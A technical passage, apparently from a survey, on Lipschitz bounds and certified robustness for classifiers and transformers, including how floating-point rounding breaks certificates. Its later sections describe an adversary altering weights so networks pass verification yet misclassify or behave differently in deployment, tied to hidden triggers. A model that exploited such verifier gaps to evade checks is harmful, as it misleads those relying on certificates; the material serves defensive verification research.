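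### How much sensitivity does competence require?

A program reads prescriptions and decides whether a pharmacist must check them. If 5 mg of a drug is a normal dose and 50 mg is dangerous, the two prescriptions need opposite decisions, though they differ by one inserted character. A classifier that gets both right has a certified radius of zero edits at each. If it is right about the first prescription, proving a radius of one edit there also proves that it is wrong about the second. Inserting "not" before "allergic to penicillin" reverses the meaning with four character edits, counting the space, or one word edit.

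Deletion makes the conflict easy to measure. With a deletion probability of p = 0.9, the smoothed scores for the two prescriptions can differ by at most 0.1, even if the prescriptions differ by a whole token. A classifier that gets both right can therefore do so only narrowly, at best scoring one 0.55 and the other 0.45.

Paraphrases have the opposite problem. "Is it fatal?" has 12 characters and "Could someone die from taking this?" has 35, so they are at least 23 edits apart, although a safety filter should treat them alike. Any radius large enough to include both questions would also include both "5 mg" and "50 mg", which are one edit apart. Tramèr and colleagues found the same conflict for images, but for many text tasks it begins at one edit, the smallest possible distance.

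Engineers might define a distance that reflects meaning by assigning 10 to inserting "not" or changing a digit and 0.1 to replacing a word with a near-synonym. The theorems allow any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, but this condition limits the distance between words linked by a chain of near-synonyms. If the steps from "hot" to "warm", "tepid", "cool" and "cold" are each 0.1, the distance from "hot" to "cold" is at most 0.4, even if the engineers want it to be larger. The right distance also depends on context, since a changed digit matters in a dose but may not matter in a page number.

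*Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) compares tasks by their sensitivity, which is roughly the number of separate parts of a text where a change to that part alone can change the right answer. Deciding whether a string of 20 zeros and ones has an odd number of ones has a sensitivity of 20, because changing any digit changes the answer. Identifying the topic of a long news item usually has a sensitivity near zero. Hahn and colleagues estimated sensitivity for 15 language tasks and found it higher for the tasks in GLUE, a collection of demanding tests of language understanding, than for simple text classification. As an example of such sensitivity, Casadio and colleagues mention that replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another.

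The Lipschitz constant depends on the single most powerful edit, wherever it occurs, while sensitivity counts how many parts of a text matter. A prescription with one decisive digit has a sensitivity of 1, but that digit is enough to rule out a correct certificate for one edit. The share of texts with such a decisive edit sets an upper limit on the certified robust accuracy any classifier can reach at a distance of one edit. This limit is probably close to 100% for news topics, but it could be close to zero for prescriptions.

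*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that transformers whose output depends on many parts of the input sit at isolated points in weight space. Slightly different weights no longer compute the same function, so training tends to find less sensitive functions. Guaranteeing stability still requires a certificate, because a network that ignores everything except one word has low sensitivity, yet changing that word can reverse its answer.

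For tasks like the prescription check, the greater danger may be a network that ignores the decisive digit. A few researchers have tried to verify that networks don't ignore relevant input in this way. Welbl and colleagues, whose work Casadio and colleagues describe, proved for some networks that deleting words from a text does not make the network more confident. A Lipschitz bound cannot rule out this failure, because a network that ignores the digit satisfies the bound most easily.

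### From scores to generated text

The models discussed so far output a class. A language model generates text by repeatedly scoring every possible next token, choosing one and adding it to the text. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) derives a Lipschitz bound for these scores by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers, assuming the input vectors have bounded length. Such a bound doesn't cover the text that the user receives.

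Suppose a model has written "This dose is" and scores "safe" at 2.00 and "unsafe" at 1.99. If it always takes the highest score, it writes "safe". A change of input that lowers the first score by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01 makes it write "unsafe" and continue from there. The scores moved by a Euclidean distance of about 0.014, well within any bound that researchers have proved for such a model. Every rule that picks a token from the scores has points where an arbitrarily small change in the scores changes the token, unless it always picks the same token.

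Many systems instead pick the next token at random, giving higher probabilities to tokens with higher scores, so the probabilities change gradually as the scores change. If "safe" and "unsafe" are the only candidates, the standard conversion gives "safe" a probability of 50.25% before the change and 49.75% after it. Over thousands of conversations, the share of each answer would hardly move, although differences at later tokens can add to the difference. But operators often multiply the scores by a large number first to make the output more predictable. With a factor of 1,000, the probability of "safe" falls from 99.995% to 0.005%.

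A system can avoid part of the problem by limiting the model's output to a few fixed answers, such as "allow" or "block". The model is then a classifier, and the system can abstain when the margin is too small to certify the required radius. This does not help when the system has to produce free-form text.

A bound could also apply from text to text, requiring the edit distance between two outputs to be at most K times the edit distance between their inputs, both counted in tokens. If no output is longer than 500 tokens, every program satisfies this with K = 500, because 500 edits are enough to turn any output into any other. If K is below 1, a single edit to the input cannot change the output, since edit distances are whole numbers. The program must then give the same output for every input, because a chain of single edits connects any two inputs. The strictest bound a useful program can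 meet is therefore K = 1, which still allows a one-token change in the question to insert "not" into the answer.

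## How large are the bounds for large models?

A language model passes its input through dozens of layers, and each one can multiply the Lipschitz bound. How large a bound can be and still be useful depends on the range of the output. If a network's scores run into the millions, a bound of 1,000 may rule out many possible changes in the score. If the output is a steering angle between −30 and 30 degrees, the same bound rules out no change once two images are 0.06 apart, because it allows the angle to differ by the full 60 degrees.

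### A test for vacuity

A Lipschitz bound L rules out no output change at input distance D if L·D is at least the output range R, the largest possible difference between two outputs. The test should use a D that matters in the application, such as the size of the sensor noise. For a classifier, the relevant range is that of the margins, because an input is certified to distance D only if its margin exceeds √2·L·D. As before, rescaling the scores does not change the result.

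*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) includes two small CIFAR-10 classifiers that are both about 45% accurate, but one has a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other a bound of 7,618.8. These bounds use the root mean square (RMS), which is the Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of entries. Because the networks have 3,072 inputs and 10 scores, multiplying by √(10/3,072) gives the Euclidean bounds, 0.87 and 435. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a certificate at the usual radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.17 in the first network and 87 in the second. For comparison, the ordinary ResNet-56 in the earlier example had a margin of 10.2. The first network's accuracy also fell more slowly under attack than the second's.

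### Why attention has no finite constant

A transformer's attention layers move information between the vectors of different tokens. An attention layer multiplies each vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The attention score between two tokens is the inner product of one token's query and the other's key, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the weighted average of all the values.

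Self-attention applies weights that depend on its input, whereas an ordinary layer's weights are fixed. Suppose each token is a single number, the query, key and value matrices all equal 1, and the tokens are 0, r and −r. The first token's scores are all 0, so it weights the three values equally and its output is 0. With r = 10, raising the first token from 0 to 0.1 changes its scores to 0.01, 1 and −1, and its output rises to about 5.8, or 58 times the change in the input. With r = 100, raising the first token from 0 to 0.01 raises its output to about 57.5, or 5,750 times the change. The ratio grows with the square of r, which has no upper limit.

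Hyunjik Kim, George Papamakarios and Andriy Mnih proved in 2021 that dot-product attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Limiting the length of the vectors restores one. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, cite a formula that Valérie Castin, Pierre Ablin and Gabriel Peyré derived in 2024. For n tokens whose vectors are no longer than r, the constant of one attention layer is at most

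√3 · ‖W‖ · √(‖A‖² · r⁴ · (4n + 1) + n),

where W is the value matrix, A combines the query and key matrices, and ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. The formula covers layers with a single set of these matrices, including those in which each token receives information only from earlier ones, as in most language models. If both norms are 1 and the text has 1,000 tokens, the limit is about 122 for r = 1 and about 11,000 for r = 10.

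These limits multiply across layers. Meyer and colleagues put the length of the longest vectors in BERT-base, an older language model with 12 attention layers, at around 30. For 512 tokens and matrices of norm 1, the formula then gives a limit of about 70,000 per layer, or about 10⁵⁸ for all 12 attention layers, without counting any other part of the network.

The inputs of a real language model are bounded because its embedding table is finite. Most transformers also normalise each vector, dividing it by its own size, so the vectors stay bounded inside the network. But normalisation magnifies the differences between small vectors, by a factor of a thousand for vectors of size 0.001 and by more for smaller ones. Designers usually add a small number ε under the square root when they calculate the size, which limits the magnification to 1/√ε. With ε = 10⁻⁶, each normalisation can still magnify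 differences by 1,000. LipsFormer, an earlier transformer, was designed to have a finite Lipschitz constant, but according to Newhouse and colleagues, its official code sets ε to 0, which may leave it with no finite bound.

### A transformer with an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues redesigned the transformer so that they could limit its bound throughout training. Two of their changes come from earlier work by Large and colleagues. The first concerns residual connections, which add each block's result to its own input, x + block(x). Even if the block is 1-Lipschitz, the sum can double distances, and 24 such connections could multiply them by 2²⁴, or almost 17 million. The new version takes a weighted average instead,

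(23/24) · x + (1/24) · block(x),

which is 1-Lipschitz whenever the block is.

The second change divides the attention scores by d instead of √d. A vector with d entries and an RMS size of 1 has a Euclidean length of √d, so the inner product of two such vectors can be as large as d. Dividing by d keeps every score between −1 and 1. Large and colleagues proved that the attention step is then 1-Lipschitz in its queries, keys and values taken together, if their RMS sizes are at most 1. A change in one token can alter its query, key and value at once, so the design also divides the layer's output by 3.

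Newhouse and colleagues then removed all normalisation and divided the GeLU activation function by its steepest slope, 1.1289. After every training step, they scaled or trimmed each weight matrix to keep its norm near or below a chosen limit.

They calculate the bound in two passes through the network. The first pass finds the largest size the vectors can reach at each point, starting from token vectors with an RMS size of at most 1. The second pass tracks the Lipschitz bound. If the bound before a residual connection is L, the bound after it is

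(23/24) · L + (1/24) · L · L_block.

For a feed-forward block (two weight matrices with the activation function between them), L_block is the product of the two matrix norms. The published formula also divides by 1.1289, which is an error because the rescaled GeLU already has a constant of 1. Correcting it raises the smallest bound below by about 6%. For an attention block, L_block includes the size limit for the values times the larger of the limits for the queries and keys, whenever that product exceeds 1.

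With a weight limit of 1, no vector can exceed a size of 1 and every block is 1-Lipschitz, so the bound does not grow with depth. The network then multiplies the final scores by 8, and its overall bound is 10.

With a weight limit of 16, the bound grows quickly. A feed-forward block can enlarge a vector by a factor of up to about 227 (16 · 16/1.1289), which the averaging reduces to about 10. Twelve of these blocks raise the size limit above 10¹². Attention multiplies two such limits, so a single attention block near the end can contribute a factor of more than 10²⁴.

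The researchers trained networks with 145 million parameters on internet text. Their baseline held the speed record in a public contest to train a network similar to GPT-2, an early language model. The table shows how often each network's top-scoring token was the actual next token, and the largest activation (a number inside the network) that the researchers observed.

| Network | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
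|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight limit 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| LipsFormer, with ε = 10⁻⁶ | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| Weight limit 8, hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 71 |
| Weight limit 8, rescaling | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| Weight limit 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight limit 16, rescaling | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
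| Contest baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The network with a bound of 10 is a poor language model. Its average loss of 5.05 is equivalent to guessing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. Matching the baseline took a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much text.

Small networks did better. A three-layer transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted the next character of Shakespeare with 60% accuracy. Its loss was lower than that of a published baseline, although the researchers caution that the baseline may not have been tuned carefully.

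### What the two bounds exclude

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ limits the change in the scores to 1 only if the input changes by less than 10⁻²⁶⁴. The smallest positive number in float32, a common number format in neural networks, is about 10⁻⁴⁵. Even for an input change that small, the bound allows the scores to change by 10²¹⁹, far more than the largest float32 number, about 3 · 10³⁸. The bound therefore doesn't rule out any float32 output for any nonzero input change that float32 can represent.

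The bound of 10 passes the test only at small distances. The distance between two texts is measured at the token position where their vectors differ most. Two unrelated token vectors of size 1 are about 1.4 apart, so the bound allows an RMS change of up to 14 in the scores when one word is replaced with an unrelated one. This network's scores have an RMS size of at most about 8, so they can't differ by more than about 16 even without the bound, which therefore excludes almost nothing for a replaced word. The RMS also averages over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a single token's score could change by up to 224 times the RMS change. The bound is useful mainly for much smaller changes to the vectors, such as rounding errors.

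### Is the constant large, or only the bound?

Predicting text does not require a constant of 10²⁶⁴. Suppose any two vectors in the embedding table are at least 0.1 apart in RMS distance, and all scores lie between −50 and 50. Two different texts of the same length are then at least 0.1 apart, and their scores for any token differ by at most 100. Every such pair therefore satisfies the condition of the extension theorem with L = 100/0.1 = 1,000. By the theorem, some function gives exactly the same scores as the language model on every text of that length and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1,000 everywhere. The theorem does not establish whether a transformer could compute this function or whether training would find it.

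Newhouse and colleagues suspect that their bound is loose, because the largest activation they saw in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. The calculation allows for vectors larger than 10¹², so ordinary text stays far from the worst case.

This does not show how large the true constant is. The batch contains ordinary text, while the constant covers every input, including vectors that correspond to no text. A small activation also doesn't imply a small slope. For example, sin(1,000,000·x) stays between −1 and 1, but its Lipschitz constant is a million.

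Even if every vector entering an attention layer had an RMS size of at most 1, the layer-by-layer formula would still give a Lipschitz bound of more than 10⁵⁰ with the weight matrices at their limit of 16. The formula multiplies the layers' constants, and nobody knows how far this product overstates the true constant of a transformer with 24 blocks.

A measured lower bound would narrow the range. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies language models with heavily rounded weights, describes the usual method. It calculates how steeply the output changes at a sample of inputs and takes the steepest slope as a lower bound on the constant. A search that found no slope above 50 would not rule out a much larger constant, because a steeper spot might lie between the samples. Newhouse and colleagues report no such measurement for their transformers, so the constant of the most accurate one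 could lie almost anywhere below 10²⁶⁴.

Measurements of softmax, one component of a transformer, nearly reach its proven limit. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax's output never changes by more than half the change in its input scores. On the attention scores of two language models, the largest measured ratios were 0.4995 for Qwen3 and 0.4999 for GPT-2. The ratio comes close to 0.5 whenever a token divides nearly all its attention equally between two others. This evidently happens with ordinary text, so a transformer component can come close to its worst case in normal use. But the result covers a single step that shrinks distances, so it does not show whether many layers ever reach their worst cases together.

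### A billion parameters with a bound of 1

A large model can have a small bound. LipNeXt, the image classifier whose certified accuracy appeared earlier, has up to 2 billion parameters and a bound of 1. Hu and colleagues build it almost entirely from operations that preserve distances, including orthogonal weight matrices, which only rotate or reflect. The product of the layers' constants is usually too pessimistic, mainly because some layers shrink what others stretch, and that doesn't happen in such a network.

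Keeping a matrix orthogonal during training is difficult because an ordinary update makes it non-orthogonal. Earlier methods recalculated an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters at every step, which is slow. Most of their networks had 32 million parameters or fewer. Hu and colleagues instead multiply the old matrix by a small rotation. The exact formula for a rotation is an infinite series, but in large networks each update is so small that the first few terms are accurate enough. This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. Once per pass through the data, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

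The network must also combine information from different parts of the image. Attention can do this but has no finite Lipschitz constant, and convolutions usually stretch some patterns and shrink others. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution over a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. (The proof assumes that pixels leaving one edge reappear at the opposite one.) Each layer of LipNeXt therefore moves a small share of the numbers at every position one step left, and equal shares one step right, up and down, leaving the rest in place. The orthogonal matrices then mix the numbers at each position.

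LipNeXt is less flexible than attention. In attention, which positions exchange information depends on the content, while LipNeXt moves the same numbers in the same directions for every image. This works tolerably well for photographs, though LipNeXt's accuracy on ImageNet is far below the 80% or more that ordinary networks have reached for years. In text, a pronoun may depend on a name 100 tokens earlier. An attention layer can connect the two directly, but shifts of one position would need at least 50 layers to bring them together. Hu and colleagues demonstrate their design only on images.

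### A bound set by noise

Randomized smoothing classifies an input by taking a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of it, without changing the network. The share of copies assigned to each class changes gradually with the input, even if the network has an enormous Lipschitz constant or no finite one.

The bound depends only on the noise if the class probability is converted to a normal quantile. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of the input is assigned a given class. The corresponding quantile, Φ⁻¹(p), is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Brau and colleagues explain that if each input value receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, then Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

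Moving the input by a distance d moves every noisy copy by d. The count changes most for a network that assigns the class to everything on one side of a plane perpendicular to the direction of the move. Φ⁻¹(p) changes by exactly d/σ for that network and by at most d/σ for any other.

If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top two classes, the certified radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

With σ = 0.5, if the network assigns 99% of the noisy copies to one class and 1% to the other, the radius is about 1.16. The formula does not depend on the network's size.

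The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a system that runs the network just once gets no protection. Voting takes many runs because the program can only estimate p from a sample. If all of 100,000 copies get the same class, the program can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is above 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. At 0.01 seconds per run, this answer takes almost 17 minutes unless many runs take place in parallel.

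The network must also recognise the noisy copies. With σ = 0.5, the noise typically shifts each colour value by half the distance from black to white. On a 224 by 224 image, it moves the input a distance of about 194, while the certified radius is at most 1.9. Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which hides more of the detail the network needs.

### What does a small constant cost?

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke prove that a network that fits its training data very closely needs many parameters to keep a small constant. For n training examples with d input values each and a network with p parameters, they show that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

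L ≥ √(n · d / p).

Fitting the examples at all takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a constant near 1 takes about n·d.

The theorem rests on three assumptions. First, the labels must be partly random, and the network must fit them closely enough to memorise some of the noise. Second, the network's parameters must not be extremely large, and small changes to them must change its output only a little. Third, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value at almost all of them. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

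The proof uses isoperimetry, which implies that any fixed function with Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value on most random inputs. The probability that it matches the noise at n points is therefore roughly e to the power −n·d/L². A network with p parameters can represent roughly e to the power p meaningfully different functions, so one of them can be expected to match the noise only if p is at least about n·d/L². Solving for L gives the formula.

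CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so n·d is about 154 million. A network with 1.5 million parameters would need a constant of about 10, and one with 154 million would need about 1. These constants assume inputs scaled to a typical length of 1. Before scaling, images of this size typically lie at a distance of about 14 from their average, so a constant of 10 on the scaled inputs is only about 0.7 on the original ones. The law therefore does not rule out a 1-Lipschitz network that memorises CIFAR-10, which is consistent with the random-label experiment described earlier. The required constant may be lower still because photographs, unlike points on a sphere, vary mainly in a few directions.

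The law does not explain the bound of 10²⁶⁴ either. For 2.8 billion training tokens, 145 million parameters and inputs of 1,000 tokens with 768 numbers each, the formula gives about 4,000. Even this figure would apply only if the model had memorised much of its training text, which is probably not true of a model that predicts 39.5% of new tokens after a short training run. Most of the gap between 4,000 and 10²⁶⁴ must come from the network's design, the training method or the looseness of the proof.

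The training method affects the size of the bound. The two CIFAR-10 classifiers with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8 are equally accurate, though the first bound is about 500 times smaller. Newhouse and colleagues trained the first with Muon, an optimiser that limits the spectral norm of each update, and the second with the more common AdamW. In about 2,400 runs on images and Shakespeare, Muon consistently gave lower loss and smaller bounds. A smaller bound doesn't always mean lower accuracy in the larger transformers either, since the network with a bound of 10¹¹⁰ is slightly more accurate than the one with 10¹³⁴.

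More data helps 1-Lipschitz networks, but slowly. Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert, as cited by Brau and colleagues, found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified robust accuracy by about 5%. If this means percentage points, a gain of 20 points would take 16 times as many images. Generative models can supply some of these images, which in some cases have raised accuracy by up to 8%.

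Training against attacks, which gives no certificate, also takes a great deal of computation. Training the best such network for CIFAR-10 to 74% accuracy under attack took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its developers estimate that this accuracy levels off at about 90%, and that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

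### Frontier language models

There seems to be no published Lipschitz bound for any frontier language model. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer of any size with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. They think Lipschitz transformers are better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) states that each of the 48 blocks of GPT-2 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which would make the whole chain of blocks 1-Lipschitz. This is hard to believe. Each block adds its result to its own input, so a constant of at most 1 would mean that this addition never moves any two inputs further apart, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that.

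Anyone can calculate the layer-by-layer product for a model with published weights, as long as its normalisation steps have a positive ε. But such models are usually much deeper than the network with 24 blocks, and their developers rarely limit the norms of the weights, so the exponent could easily be in the hundreds again.

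## Does the proof hold for the program that runs?

The theorems so far treat every input, weight and score as a real number, but a computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds the result of almost every calculation. Numbers in float32 have 24 significant binary digits, so rounding normally changes a result by at most one part in 17 million, but even this is enough to break a Lipschitz bound.

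A program that adds 16,777,216 (2²⁴) to its input and then subtracts the same number has L = 1 in real arithmetic, because its output equals its input. But just above 2²⁴, float32 can store only even whole numbers. With an input of 1, the sum lies halfway between two of them, the standard rule rounds it down, and the program returns 0. The next larger float32 input, about 1.00000012, pushes the sum past the halfway point, and the program returns 2. The outputs differ by almost 17 million times as much as the inputs.

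Rounding can move a network's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the running network is not a Lipschitz function, as Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out. (Float32 has only finitely many numbers, so a largest ratio does exist, but it can be far too large to be useful.)

The result also depends on the order of the calculations. In float64, which has 53 significant binary digits, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses such sums to prove that a method can correctly bound the network in exact arithmetic and still fail to bound the deployed one. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order on each run, so the same program can give different scores for the same input.

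### Errors in the certifier

Rounding also affects the program that calculates the bound, as do ordinary programming mistakes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) identifies three flaws in the code that Leino and colleagues published for their globally robust networks, each of which could produce false certificates.

One flaw was in the calculation of spectral norms. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it. When a layer's weights are very small, the length can be smaller than 10⁻⁹, and the calculated norm comes out too low. For an MNIST network prepared to trigger the flaw, the code reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 certified images, out of 10,000 in the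 test set.

The code for the abstain score also mishandled ties. If all classes had the same score, it found no runner-up and certified the output at any distance, even though the input was exactly on a decision boundary. Finally, rounding could make the code calculate a Lipschitz constant of 0 for a network with extremely small weights, and the code then certified every output.

These flaws were in the code and do not affect the theorems of Leino and colleagues. They also made little difference for an honestly trained MNIST network. At a radius of 0.3, the code certified 95.76% of the test images, and the corrected calculation certified 95.74%.

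Another problem is that the code estimated spectral norms with power iteration. This method starts with a random vector v, repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM (the matrix M followed by its transpose), and measures how much M stretches the result. No vector stretches by more than the spectral norm, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. Suppose M triples a vector's first coordinate and doubles its second, so its norm is 3. Starting from (1, 1), the estimates are 2.55, 2.86 and 2.97, but starting from (0, 1), the estimate stays at 2 no matter how many steps are run.

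An estimate that is too low makes the certified radius too large, and the errors multiply across layers. If the estimate is 5% too low in each of ten layers, their product is 40% too low and the radius is 67% too large.

Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm. Replacing M by MᵀM squares the spectral norm, so after k replacements, the 2ᵏ-th root of the resulting matrix's Frobenius norm is still an upper bound on the original spectral norm. For the matrix above, the successive bounds are 3.61, 3.14 and 3.01. Stopping early gives a looser bound, which can reduce the number of certificates but cannot produce a false one.

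The certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about code. The proof shows that if the program certifies an output at distance ε, the network assigns the same class to every input within ε of any input that produces that output. The proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices. The program calculates with exact fractions, and when it rounds one, it adds an upper limit on the rounding error to the bound.

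Calculating the norms took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. On CIFAR-10, certified robust accuracy was 35.95% at a radius of 0.141. The certifier handles only dense ReLU networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, and it does not allow bias terms (constants added to a neuron's sum). The proof also assumes that the network itself computes with real numbers.

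### False certificates from a correct certifier

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) was the first paper to show that rounding in the network can make a certificate false. Jia and Rinard tested a verifier that looks for the exact lowest margin in a norm ball, so it leaves no slack to absorb rounding. They darkened 64 test images until each only just passed, then ran the networks with five programs. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and program, they found an image inside the certified ball that the network classified differently. A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of these.

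A Lipschitz bound usually overstates how fast the scores change, but this slack does not always absorb the rounding. Murray tested this with the verified certifier and the three float32 networks from its original evaluation, trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. For each network, he collected 30 pairs of inputs in which the first had a certificate that covered the second, yet the running network gave them different classes. The certified distances ranged from about 4 · 10⁻⁸ to 2 · 10⁻⁶. Changing one colour value by a single brightness step moves an image about 2,000 times as far as the largest of these.

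Murray also searched around ordinary test images at the standard radii for these networks (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141) and found no false certificates. The search could have missed some, but rounding errors in these networks are very small and most images pass the check by a comfortable margin.

The outcome was different when Murray acted as an adversary who controlled the weights. He altered the three networks to greatly increase their rounding errors, while reducing accuracy by less than two percentage points. At the standard radii, he then found false certificates for 24 MNIST images (0.25% of those certified), 204 Fashion MNIST images (2.5%) and 370 CIFAR-10 images (7.9%). Each certified image and its counterexample were ordinary image files with whole-number brightness values. The true numbers may be higher, because the search was incomplete.

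This weakens the earlier conclusion about hidden triggers, that a buyer who distrusts the supplier can still rely on a certificate calculated from the delivered weights. A calculation in real arithmetic gives almost the same result for the altered and the original network, so it does not protect against a supplier who exploits rounding. Szász and colleagues found a more serious version of the problem. They built networks that pass verification but behave differently in a particular deployment environment, and none of the verifiers they tested detected this.

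### A separate allowance for rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem, because the output change it allows, L · d, shrinks to zero with the distance d between inputs, while rounding error does not. Murray therefore keeps the bound for real arithmetic and adds a separate bound on the rounding error.

Let K be a bound on how fast the gap between two class scores can change in real arithmetic (at most √2 · L). Let E be a limit on the rounding error in this gap at the original input x, and E′ a limit that holds at every input within ε of x. For any such input x′,

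running gap at x′ ≥ real gap at x′ − E′

≥ real gap at x − K · ε − E′

≥ running gap at x − E − K · ε − E′.

The class cannot change if the last line is positive for every rival class. With K = 1.41 and ε = 0.5, the Lipschitz term is 0.71. A gap of 1.2 then passes if E and E′ are each 0.1, but fails if they are each 0.3.

The certifier calculates these limits layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the errors it receives by slightly more than its spectral norm, and it adds new errors that grow with the size of the numbers it handles. In a float32 sum of n products, the new error is at most about n/2²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values. For 3,072 inputs, this is about 0.02%. The certifier also checks that no number can exceed the largest value the format can store.

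The table shows the share of test inputs that received a certificate, whether or not the prediction was right. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in float64 before deployment and used the measurements to replace part of the worst-case estimate. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, and HIGGS contains measurements from simulated particle collisions.

| Data | Radius | Real arithmetic | With rounding limit | With measurements |
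|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, while the Lipschitz term grows with the radius. A CIFAR-10 image vector is about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for the EMNIST characters. The network's size is not the cause, since the EMNIST network with 62 classes has the same hidden layers.

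GPUPoly, a sharper verifier that tracks the range of values inside the network, lost even more accuracy to rounding. On CIFAR-10, its certified robust accuracy fell from 41.26% in real arithmetic to 3.00% with float32 rounding included, while the Lipschitz method's fell from 35.95% to 27.52% with measurements. The comparison favored GPUPoly, because it covered a smaller set of input changes and Murray's setup counted only part of its rounding error.

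Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate from the searches. It certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard radii. It is also much faster than its predecessor, taking 19.5 seconds to calculate the norms for CIFAR-10. Its theorems have machine-checked proofs, but its code is unverified. Murray wrote the code, about 2,000 lines of Python, with the help of generative AI and audited it. A user can therefore choose verified code that ignores rounding in the network, or unverified code that accounts for it.

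### What a safety argument has to list

A certificate for a network in float32 does not carry over to the same network in another format. In float16, which has 11 significant binary digits, Murray found false certificates at radii of up to 0.009, which is larger than a change of two brightness steps in one colour value. In float64, the false certificates had radii of at most 5 · 10⁻¹⁵, and accounting for rounding removed no certificates.

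The argument must also name the hardware and software that run the network. Murray's error formula holds for any order of addition, so it covers parallel hardware that reorders sums, although the machine-checked proof assumes one fixed order. The formula does not cover special hardware routines that combine several operations. Standard libraries can also break the assumptions. TensorFlow replaces float32 results below about 10⁻³⁸ with zero, so Murray ran the networks without it and separately calculated how much to add to the error limits for such software. Jia and Rinard recommend that every verifier state what it requires of the program that runs the network.

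The certified radius is a distance at the network's input, so preprocessing changes what it means for the original data. Suppose the software divides every colour value by 0.25 before the network receives it. This makes all distances four times as large, so a certified radius of 0.4 at the network's input corresponds to 0.1 in the original image. The HIGGS radius in the table is likewise in standard deviations of each measurement, not physical units. If preprocessing also compresses or rounds the image, the argument must separately bound the resulting error.

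Quantization stores weights, and often the numbers passed between layers, with fewer digits to save memory and time. This produces a different network, so its margins and bounds need to be recalculated. But quantization can also make verification easier, because whole numbers add up exactly in any order as long as the sums fit the format, and engineers can limit the error from the remaining rounding steps. Jia and Rinard suggest this approach, as do Szász and colleagues.

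Finally, the argument should state who supplied the weights. If the developers trained the network themselves and protected the weights, Murray's searches suggest that rounding is a minor concern in float32 at the usual radii. If the weights came from someone the developers do not trust, they need a proof that accounts for rounding.

### Large models in low precision

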